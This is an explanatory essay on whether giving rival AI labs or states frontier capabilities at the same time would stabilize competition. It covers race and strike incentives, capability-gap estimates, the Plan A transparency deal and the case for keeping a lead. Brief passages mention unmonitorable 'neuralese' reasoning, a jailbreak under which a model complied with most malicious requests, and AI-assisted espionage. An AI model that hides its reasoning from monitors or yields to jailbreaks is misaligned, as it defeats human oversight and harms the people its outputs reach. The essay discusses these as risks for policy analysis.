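# Giving rivals frontier AI capabilities at the same time: would it stabilize competition or spread risk?

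## What releasing a capability to rivals at the same moment means

Simultaneous release means making a new AI capability available to two or more rivals at the same moment. The rivals may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, above all the United States and China. Usually, one side gets a capability first, and the others get it months later through their own work, by copying, or when the leader puts it on sale. Supporters of simultaneous release hope it would give rivals less reason to race or to attack each other. Opponents expect it to arm an adversary and put dangerous tools in more hands.

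Suppose a laboratory builds a model that finds software flaws far better than any earlier model. The same skill can be used to repair a power company's systems or break into them. The laboratory could give the model only to its own government, or also to allies and the companies that run critical systems. Anthropic did roughly the latter in April 2026 when, according to the think tank ORF Middle East, it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organizations. The laboratory could also give the model to everyone on the same day, including a rival state.

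If a developer gives a model only to its own government, that government can use it to repair its networks. Until the rival has something similar, the government can also search the rival's networks for holes the rival does not know about. This head start is a first-mover advantage, meaning what a side gains from having a capability before its rival, beyond what it gains from having it at all. Simultaneous release removes that advantage but still lets the government repair its networks. The size of the advantage removed depends on the gap, which is how far the leader's capability is ahead of the follower's, in months or on some scale of capability.

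The rival cannot tell from outside whether the government is repairing systems or breaking into them, so it has to prepare for the worse possibility. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. What one side does for its own safety makes the other less safe, the other responds in kind, and both can end up worse off though neither meant harm. Sharing the capability brings the two sides to parity, meaning that the gap between them is near zero. This may offer a way out of the dilemma, but parity won't necessarily calm either side.

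### Racing and striking

Two states with equally capable AI can still have reason to race. Suppose each chooses between developing AI carefully and hurrying. If both are careful, each gets 3 points of whatever it values. If both hurry, they stay level but skip safety work, and each gets 1. If only one hurries, it pulls ahead and gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, 1 rather than 0 if the rival hurries), so both hurry and each gets 1.

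Now suppose either state could strike the other's data centers. The attacker would gain 2 points from the strike, but enough would survive for the victim to retaliate, and the attacker would then lose 5. Attacking would therefore mean a net loss of 3 points, so neither state attacks. The two states have crisis stability, meaning that neither gains by striking first in a confrontation, but they lack race stability, which would mean that neither gains by speeding up its development.

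The reverse can also happen. Suppose both states have stopped developing and their capabilities are as equal as before, but a first strike would now destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. The attacker no longer loses 5 to retaliation, so an attack is worth 2. Each state then has a reason to strike first, especially if it suspects the other of the same reasoning.

The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about real states. They illustrate that "sharing would stabilize the competition" combines two claims, and that an argument for one may not support the other. They also illustrate that any single act of sharing is limited, because it makes the rivals equal on this year's model but leaves them free to compete for next year's.

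### What a laboratory can hand over

"Releasing a capability" covers very different transfers. The table runs roughly from the least to the most.

| What the laboratory hands over | What the receiver can then do alone | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and patches | Repair the listed flaws, or exploit them against anyone who has not repaired them yet; it gains no means of finding new ones | No, though a finding loses its value to attackers as others install the patch |
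| Use through an interface | Nothing without the maker, whose servers run the model; it keeps the answers it has already received | Yes, as to future use |
| Research methods | Train a model of its own, if it has the chips, data and staff | No |
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Run, copy and alter the model, and remove its safeguards | No |
| Computing power | Run the model on a large scale and train the next one | Rented capacity, yes; delivered chips, hardly |

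A developer that shares a capability with rivals gives up much more control by releasing the model's weights than by offering access through an interface. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains why. A developer that keeps its model behind an interface can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses those options, and anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy on a private system that nobody monitors.

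Interface access is only partly reversible, however. A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation, and can keep using those answers after the interface is switched off. The blogger thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was "somewhat distilled." A rival that gets interface access for six months may therefore keep part of the capability afterwards.

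Weights are not obviously more valuable to a rival than methods. A rival can use weights immediately, but as ORF Middle East points out, a company that publishes them still keeps its training data and training recipe to itself. A state that receives only the recipe has to spend time and money before it has a working model, but it then also knows how to build the successor. Methods could well be worth more to a rival with plenty of chips.

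Computing power is at the bottom of the table because everything above it, except a list of patches, depends on it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese laboratory publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, and supposes that attackers would still need racks of chips to use it against anyone. A single attempt is cheap: AISI put one long run of a simulated network attack at about $85 with two Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running thousands of attempts at once takes far more computing power, which is one reason rivals with equal access to a model may not be equally powerful.

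### Which rivals, and on whose decision

Two companies in one country can enforce a contract in court, their government can impose a rule on both, and neither is likely to attack the other's data centers. States have no court that could enforce a bargain between them, and they have the means to attack each other. Race stability therefore applies to both companies and states, while crisis stability applies mostly to states.

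Once a release is public, the two kinds of rivalry are hard to separate. If OpenAI puts a model on open sale to level the field with Anthropic, laboratories in China can try to access it the same day. The two countries' industries also differ in structure. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of capable model makers in China, including a food-delivery company. Gul is writing about competitiveness, but the difference also matters for sharing, because an agreement among three firms would cover most of the American frontier, whereas in China only the state could sign for everybody.

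It matters just as much whether one side releases by its own choice or all sides release under a mutual rule. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, decided on its own to release the model's weights, though no rival had promised anything in return. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish them eleven days after launch, for companies and governments anywhere to run.

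Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a mutual rule under which no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their internal research. Both rules are meant for companies, and a company could comply by selling access through an interface while keeping its weights private. In the example of the two hurrying states, a rule of this kind would lower the 4 that a state gets for pulling ahead, because everyone else could soon use what it built. A one-sided release would not lower the 4 for a rival that does not reciprocate.

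### How large the gaps were in late 2026

A gap in months is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level of capability. This is hard to measure because it is hard to determine what level either has reached.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the spring's most carefully documented estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and treats the odds of success as depending only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek's model scored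 closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, but on a software engineering test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Although CAISI is an agency of one of the two competitors, its estimate deserves more weight because it fixed its set of tests before seeing results, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

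The same effect makes percentage gaps nearly useless here. That same spring, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. When both sides already score near the top of a test, the gap between them can hardly be more than a small percentage.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI also reports that the top of the index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months, not four. But the frontier advances in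 jumps, so just after the leader makes one, a follower can be close in time and still far behind in ability.

Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and beat the newest American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Within days, estimates of the American lead fell. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, whose owner, Alibaba, had just released its own model. The newsletter Interconnects guessed three to five months, down from six to nine. thezvi said at least four months and more likely six.

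Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models at hacking, the skill in the opening example. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Neither institute converted these results into a lag in months. For open-weight models a little older than Kimi K3, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

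In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Taken together, the evidence seems to support a gap of roughly four to eight months between public models. So the laboratory with the flaw-finding model is probably deciding whether its rival gets a similar model now or in about half a year, not whether the rival ever gets one.

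The gap between American companies is harder to express in months. GDPx is a deliberately difficult benchmark of professional and scientific work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for the best model from any other developer.

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but companies use their models internally first. The internal lag is the time between a company's first internal use of a model and the moment outsiders can see or use it. Brinton used a chart by the evaluation group METR to estimate that between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees was about 5 points ahead of the best public one on a capability index similar to Epoch's. If points on the two indexes are comparable,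 that is around four months of progress. The estimate leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had the model.

People inside the companies value this head start. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while OpenAI had it and the public did not. Sottiaux added that the jump in productivity had let the company move some plans up by six months. For some models, the lag may never end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether certain models can be released safely at all.

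The internal lag also affects estimates of the gap between countries. If American laboratories hold back about four months of progress and Chinese ones release theirs almost at once, the true gap is the public gap plus those four months, perhaps close to a year. The assumption about Chinese laboratories is shaky. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the security expert Alex Stamos warned that China may well have very good models that it keeps private.

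### Three positions

One camp would release frontier capabilities to rivals at the same time, so that nobody has a lead worth racing for or attacking to prevent. A second would have the leader keep its lead and use the extra months for safety work and defense. The third would have the leader trade only some of its technology for restraint it can verify.

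## The case for giving rivals frontier AI at the same time

The most detailed plan for sharing AI advances with everyone at once comes from the AI Futures Project. The nonprofit is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) ends in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the group had followed this warning with a proposal, *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The deal it describes is now usually called Plan A, after the story's subtitle.

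Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, described its four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The governments would buy time, open nearly all AI research to the public, spread AI widely, and make the growth in computing power reversible in case the deal collapses. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to "catch up to the frontier," so parity is one of the plan's aims.

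The deal would start with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips and moving nearly all existing ones into data centers that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander says China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be better than the likely alternative.

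### How the research would become public

Under what the plan calls total research transparency, there would be two kinds of data center. Inference data centers would run finished, approved models for customers, accepting requests from anyone but releasing only verified model outputs. Research data centers would handle training and experiments. Several companies would share a campus, each still running its own facilities, while American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, made sure that each company logged what it did.

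The logs would go into two databases on the campus. An opaque database would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and no human could look inside it, including the company's own staff. A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out as they work. A third database, open to everybody, would record all information that entered or left the campus. An outsider could have an AI search the internal database and write a short report on a line of research, which everyone could read.

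The plan would cap outgoing information at about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for the space. Code and reports are small enough to fit through, whereas model weights are enormous, but the cap would only slow down a thief. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would get through in about 32 days if nothing else used the line. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model this way would take decades, but at the full rate, only a model a couple of hundred times larger would take that long. A thief would also have to disguise the weights, because everything that leaves is copied to the public database. The weights of finished models also have to reach the inference data centers through a much faster channel that the cap does not cover, so the plan's security depends heavily on guarding that channel.

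Anyone could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. Rivals would therefore learn each other's methods and be able to use each other's models, but would never get the weights. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it would withhold the weights because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code.

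### Why a shared discovery would be less worth racing for

An AI company's main protection against competitors is know-how they lack. According to the AI Futures Project, this gives each company a strong incentive to look for better algorithms, including risky ones, but the incentive weakens if every competitor sees each discovery immediately.

The project's example is research into AI reasoning that humans cannot read. Today's models typically write out their reasoning in words, which people or other programs can check for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers, sometimes called neuralese, might be more capable, but nobody could follow its reasoning. Every company might prefer that none of them build such a model, yet each has a reason to work on it in case a competitor builds one first.

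If all research were public, a company could safely avoid developing neuralese, because it would see at once if anyone else made a serious attempt. It would also gain little by going first, because its competitors would get the method immediately and its own model would be harder to monitor. If only government auditors could see the research, companies would again have reason to fear that a rival was developing neuralese unseen, and they would again stand to gain by going first. A company that had already invested in neuralese might also try to persuade the government that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

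This argument relies on two effects: companies stop worrying about a rival's secret breakthrough, and the prize for making one disappears. The first seems more secure, because it only requires that each company can see what the others are doing. The second depends on how quickly the others can use what they see. The discoverer has the people who understand the method best, and perhaps the chips to exploit it, so even a published discovery could bring a head start of some weeks. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, names two more motives that would remain: many researchers enjoy making AI more capable whatever it pays, and an advance that improves everybody's models can enlarge the whole market. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes from formal work on the question that rival firms need both trust and transparency to slow down.

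If everyone had the same algorithms, competition would also shift to chips and data, which would favor companies with the money to buy more chips. To limit this, Plan A would cap the growth of computing power and set a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise together. Without those limits, publishing every algorithm could lead companies to race to build data centers instead of developing new ideas.

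Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory, objected that compulsory disclosure would damage the incentive to innovate. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that this was "a feature, not a bug." Both expect the policy to weaken the incentive for commercial research, but they disagree about whether that would be good. Their agreement about the effect is useful because Krier has no wish to help the plan.

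However, companies would also have less incentive to do safety research, because competitors could use their safety techniques for free. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models. The patents are meant to restore a small first-mover advantage for safety research.

The project also concedes that its plan could encourage "safety theater." If a laboratory could not keep embarrassing results private, it might avoid testing whether its model lies or cheats, and instead choose research that makes it look good.

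OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that openness balances power. They promised to publish their research and said that AI in many hands would be safer than AI controlled by one company. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its best models, citing competition as well as safety. Google's experience raises a problem for the incentive argument. In 2017 it published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Openness made the competition more even, but the race that followed was faster than before. The comparison with Plan A is imperfect because Google published by choice and its rivals could keep their own improvements to themselves, which Plan A would not allow.

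### Why the plan accepts so many leaks

A secret project can read anything the public can read. The AI Futures Project therefore compared total research transparency with two more closed designs. Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers would be inside a guarded boundary, auditors from both countries would watch them, and the public would get redacted reports. The researchers could still go home, taking much of what they knew with them. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would have to stay inside and could tell the outside world almost nothing.

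The project made what it calls very rough guesses about what share of algorithms would leak under each design. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also gives one co-author's estimates of the other quantities.

| Design | Algorithms that leak | Total AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
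| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The figure for algorithms is only 67% under total transparency because some improvements, such as huge collections of training tasks, are hard to pass on. The next column is lower because the co-author credits half of AI progress to algorithms and data and the other half to computing power used in training. A secret project benefits from the second half only if it steals the weights, and the co-author expects 10% of them to leak. Half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%.

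If these guesses are roughly right, moving from total to filtered transparency would keep another 14% of progress away from secret projects. It would also cut the safety-relevant information that reaches the public from 90% to 40%. The project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Regulators would have to decide which training methods to ban and which risks to take. If the research were secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies being regulated.

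The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose writer works at METR, describes how secrecy affected METR's assessment of the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see everything the companies had provided. In a related exercise, only one METR employee had access, and they spent three weeks hiding the findings from their manager. When METR could finally talk to more people, they raised considerations that it had missed. This is one insider's account, but it gives a reason to think that secrecy makes risk assessments worse.

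The project also doubts that anyone could keep algorithms from a determined state, since people can memorize them. The research organization RAND agrees that algorithms are harder to protect than weights but does not consider the problem intractable. It warns that leaks could save an adversary years, because algorithmic improvements have been equivalent to tripling computing power every year.

That rate matters for Plan A because published improvements would also help a country cheating on the deal. The project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, or one 200th. At a threefold gain per year, five years of published improvements would multiply what the secret project could do with that share by 243, enough to match what all the world's computing power could do when the deal began. Plan A therefore has to slow the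 discovery of new algorithms as well as publish them. It tries to do so by having regulators steer companies toward progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, calls the plan's transparency "a great goal, provided that covert projects can be suppressed," though the reviewer has become more nervous about that condition. The plan's estimates of how much computing power a secret project would need are plausible but uncertain. Other critics would rather restrict the publication of AI research altogether. They fear that open research will produce an algorithm so efficient that it needs no giant data center, which would make chip controls useless.

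The deal could also collapse after the algorithms are published. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. If that happened, many companies in many countries would start the new race with the same published algorithms, whereas today only a handful could compete for the lead. The plan is to destroy the computing power built since the deal began. That might bring the number of chips back to its old level, but companies would still know the algorithms.

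### Who would object, and who would settle disputes

The leader has the most to lose from total transparency. The AI Futures Project expects the top AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose it. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but says it would mean nearly wiping out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and giving up much of America's lead over China. Its writer expects the world to settle for outside audits. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. One author has said, in a discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that the plan could work with looser rules than total transparency.

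Krier's other main worry is that the monitoring would give governments tools for repression. The AI Futures Project replied that the US government can already look inside American data centers, and that the plan would let the public and foreign governments see what it sees. This is a fair answer for research but a weaker one for ordinary use, because most of the computing power that serves customers would also be subject to monitoring, and the public could not see what a government did with their conversations.

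A more damaging criticism comes from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. It quotes a scene from the plan, set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, where an AI keeps learning while it works, and the transparency rules make this known worldwide. The economic value could be huge, but regulators judge a model safe by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators are content, while the Americans want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

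The critic points out that agreements usually exist to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has rules for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Plan A has few steps between arguing and what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New American data centers would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own machines before the other side could seize them. The critic asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." A dispute procedure may also be hard to add, because with two main parties there is no tiebreaker, and neither is likely to accept one that the other controls.

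One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but still considered transparency with case-by-case bargaining much better than the current situation. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to sign because they would be giving their greatest rival a sure way to cripple their economy in return for protection against a much less definite danger. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a warning about a dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

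The reply works as a comparison with having no deal, but it doesn't explain why anyone would sign this one. Simultaneous release itself is also a problem in the 2031 scene, because the method the two presidents want to ban is already public by the time they speak. They can forbid companies to use it in monitored data centers, but they can't take it back from a secret project whose researchers have read about it.

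The critic also doubts that China would think it needed a deal, estimating America's lead in AI at about eight months and noting that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other areas. The author concedes that the argument for China's participation would be much weaker if China caught up or did not see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. The author adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally does.

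### Sharing the model and keeping the research private

Internal model transparency, a proposal from September 2026, would share much less and would not need a treaty. As soon as a laboratory began using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival laboratories use it too, but it could keep its weights, code and data to itself. Unlike Patel's and Brinton's rules, which would tie a company's internal use of a model to its public release, this proposal would not require any public release.

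The case for simultaneous access centers on the automation of AI research. A laboratory with a model that is good at AI research can use it to build better models in every field, so its rivals feel they have to automate too. Laboratories already guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch. The advantage may also grow. *Model access for third parties*, which calls for giving outside safety researchers the same models as insiders, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It suggests that the resulting difference in research speed could rise from twofold to sixtyfold as AI takes over more of the work.

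In the proposal's example, Google DeepMind's model is excellent at science but mediocre at coding, while Anthropic's is better at coding. Today, Anthropic can use its model's coding skill to build a successor that beats DeepMind's at science. Under the rule, DeepMind could use the same Anthropic model. If DeepMind also had better scientific data, which it would not have to share, it could build the better science model. It would then benefit more than Anthropic from the coding skill that Anthropic had paid to develop.

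If rival laboratories got frontier AI at the same time, each would have a reason to let the others pay for developing it. The proposal predicts that they would free-ride on each other's coding models, invest much less in automating research, and spend the money on things they can keep to themselves, such as data. Progress would slow without a regulator having to decide which models are dangerous.

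How much the rule would discourage laboratories from building coding models depends on what else those models earn. In an invented example, building a model costs a laboratory 3, the research lead it brings is worth 4, and sales bring in 2. Without the rule, the laboratory gains 3, so it builds the model. With the rule, the lead is worth nothing and the laboratory would lose 1, so it doesn't. If sales bring in 5 instead, it builds the model either way. According to the proposal itself, coding models already earn a great deal, as Anthropic's growth shows, and the rule would remove only one of the motives for building them.

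Jeremy Howard made a related suggestion in June 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the top model would promise not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard reasoned that the frontier could not advance, "by definition," and that nobody would gain dangerous power over the rest. But a follower could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. Howard himself would rather open up self-improving AI than slow it down, and he offered the idea as a test for those who say they want a slowdown.

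Supporters of internal model transparency also argue that it would make it harder for any single company to pull far ahead and would let outsiders test models that the public never sees. An OpenAI model meant only for internal research was behind a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and safety teams at other laboratories might have spotted the problem if they had been able to use the model. But outside testing does not require giving competitors access; only the argument about incentives does. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, for example, calls for more oversight of internal models while protecting them from rival companies and foreign adversaries.

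By the proposal's own account, the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, because laboratories that had fallen behind would get the best tools and could compete again. That could do lasting harm, since a slowdown is easier to arrange among three companies than among ten. The proposal does not specify which companies the rule would cover or how to stop a laboratory from charging its rivals absurd prices. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a laboratory could give its rivals a weakened version, and the US government currently lacks the technical capacity to police what companies do with models internally.

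The rule could begin with American companies alone, on the theory that the race is mainly between them. Chinese laboratories could then keep automating their research without constraint while the United States gave up some of its lead. If that disadvantage were too great, the two countries could adopt the rule together. According to the proposal, China would agree because the rule favors whoever is behind, and compliance would be easy to check because American researchers would only need to confirm that they could use whatever model a Chinese laboratory's own researchers were using. But they could check only the models they knew about, and a laboratory that wanted to cheat would not tell them about its best one.

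## The case for keeping the lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI think a rule that favors whoever is behind would make the country less safe as well as reduce its profits. The best known of them, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2025), urged the incoming Trump administration in a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article to secure "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world."

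Amodei and RAND call the strategy an "entente," according to *The AGI Entente Delusion* by the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks it would harm American security. Amodei described its latest form in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chip-making machines freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. It would make membership more and more attractive until, ideally, the whole world had joined. The strategy therefore involves a lot of sharing, but rivals would first have to accept the coalition's standards. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept one of these, the rejection of AI-powered repression.

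Chips are central to the strategy because China finds them hardest to replace. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it stopped Chinese laboratories from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic also refuses to serve any firm in the world that is majority-owned by Chinese entities, according to Chhabra's (2025) testimony for the company in the US Senate. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it could profit from the restrictions it recommends.

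The US government shares the goal but has pursued it unevenly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. A congressional commission had already recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. But in 2025 the administration also decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, after earlier blocking the sales. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that the decision angered national security experts in Washington because the chip is very useful for running AI models.

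### Time to spend on safety

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, Amodei argued that a lead could make AI safer. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it.

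A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei prefers holding China back, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described the time gained through export controls as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

A longer lead allows a longer delay. Amodei's example uses a quarter of the lead. A quarter of the four-to-eight-month gap between public models would be one or two months, and a six-month delay would use up most or all of that gap. A quarter of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would be three to six months.

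Simultaneous release would eliminate the lead that lets one side slow down without falling behind, so any extra time would have to come from both sides agreeing to slow down. Amodei told Schneider that such agreements are worth trying and might make things 10% safer. He doubted that two competing superpowers would pause without compelling evidence that AI threatened civilization.

### What a rival government could do with the capability

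Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit on repression. A government could use it to read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the regime. Armed drones could follow dissidents without any soldier's agreement. He is most worried about China, which has already used AI surveillance against the Uyghurs.

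Amodei also expects governments to use AI against other countries. He says a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

Amodei thinks parity would not solve either problem. Even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people. Equal models also might not mean equal military strength. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine them with its large industrial base.

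These are good reasons not to give a repressive government a capability it lacks, but weaker reasons to value a lead of a few months, because a police force that gets a surveillance model half a year later can still use it for decades. Preventing repression would require indefinitely keeping China from running such models on a large scale. Amodei thinks China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, though he expects the critical period to come well before then. A delay is more useful against attacks from abroad, since the countries at risk can use the time to repair their defenses.

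Amodei also warns that democratic governments could use the same tools against their own citizens, and that AI companies could abuse the tools too. He therefore wants legal limits on both governments and companies, as well as a lead over China.

### A lead as a bargaining chip

Anthropic supports talks with China about AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. China would then have more reason to make concessions. If the United States gave away its model weights or research methods first, it would have less to offer in return for restraint. It would keep more leverage by offering access to its models through an interface, because it could withdraw that access later.

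China Books Review's *Before parity*, published shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for May 2026, makes this argument in more detail. It argues that the United States should neither rush to exploit its lead nor cooperate too early. Deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's hacking. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to look for flaws in the software of selected Chinese companies, with a cap on usage. Both countries would also promise that if one built a far stronger model, the other would get time to strengthen its defenses.

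Past hacking is the main reason for these conditions. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for an espionage campaign that ran largely without human help.

But an AI lead quickly loses its value in negotiations. China Books Review reports that Amodei believes others could replicate Mythos within six to twelve months. The article also draws on the history of nuclear weapons to suggest that serious talks about controlling AI will not be possible until China has comparable capabilities. If that is right, the United States will have lost most of its leverage by the time China is ready to bargain. Anthropic, however, expects talks to go best while the gap is large.

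There is little evidence so far on whether an American lead in AI helps secure safety commitments from rivals. While American AI was ahead, the Biden administration and China agreed that only humans would control nuclear weapons. But both countries had their own reasons to want that, so the agreement is weak evidence that the lead helped.

### Caution in a close race

A lead may also make both sides more careful because neither feels pressed by a close rival. Amodei told Schneider that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, given AI's economic and military value. Opponents of American AI laws already argue that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Amodei supports some of those laws, but he called the argument "absolutely correct."

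Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to stop them. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

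Those figures suggest that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a close race is the cause. American laboratories were also competing closely with one another, and they did better on the same test. A larger lead over China also wouldn't end the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei answers that American law can restrain that competition.

### How companies and governments used their leads

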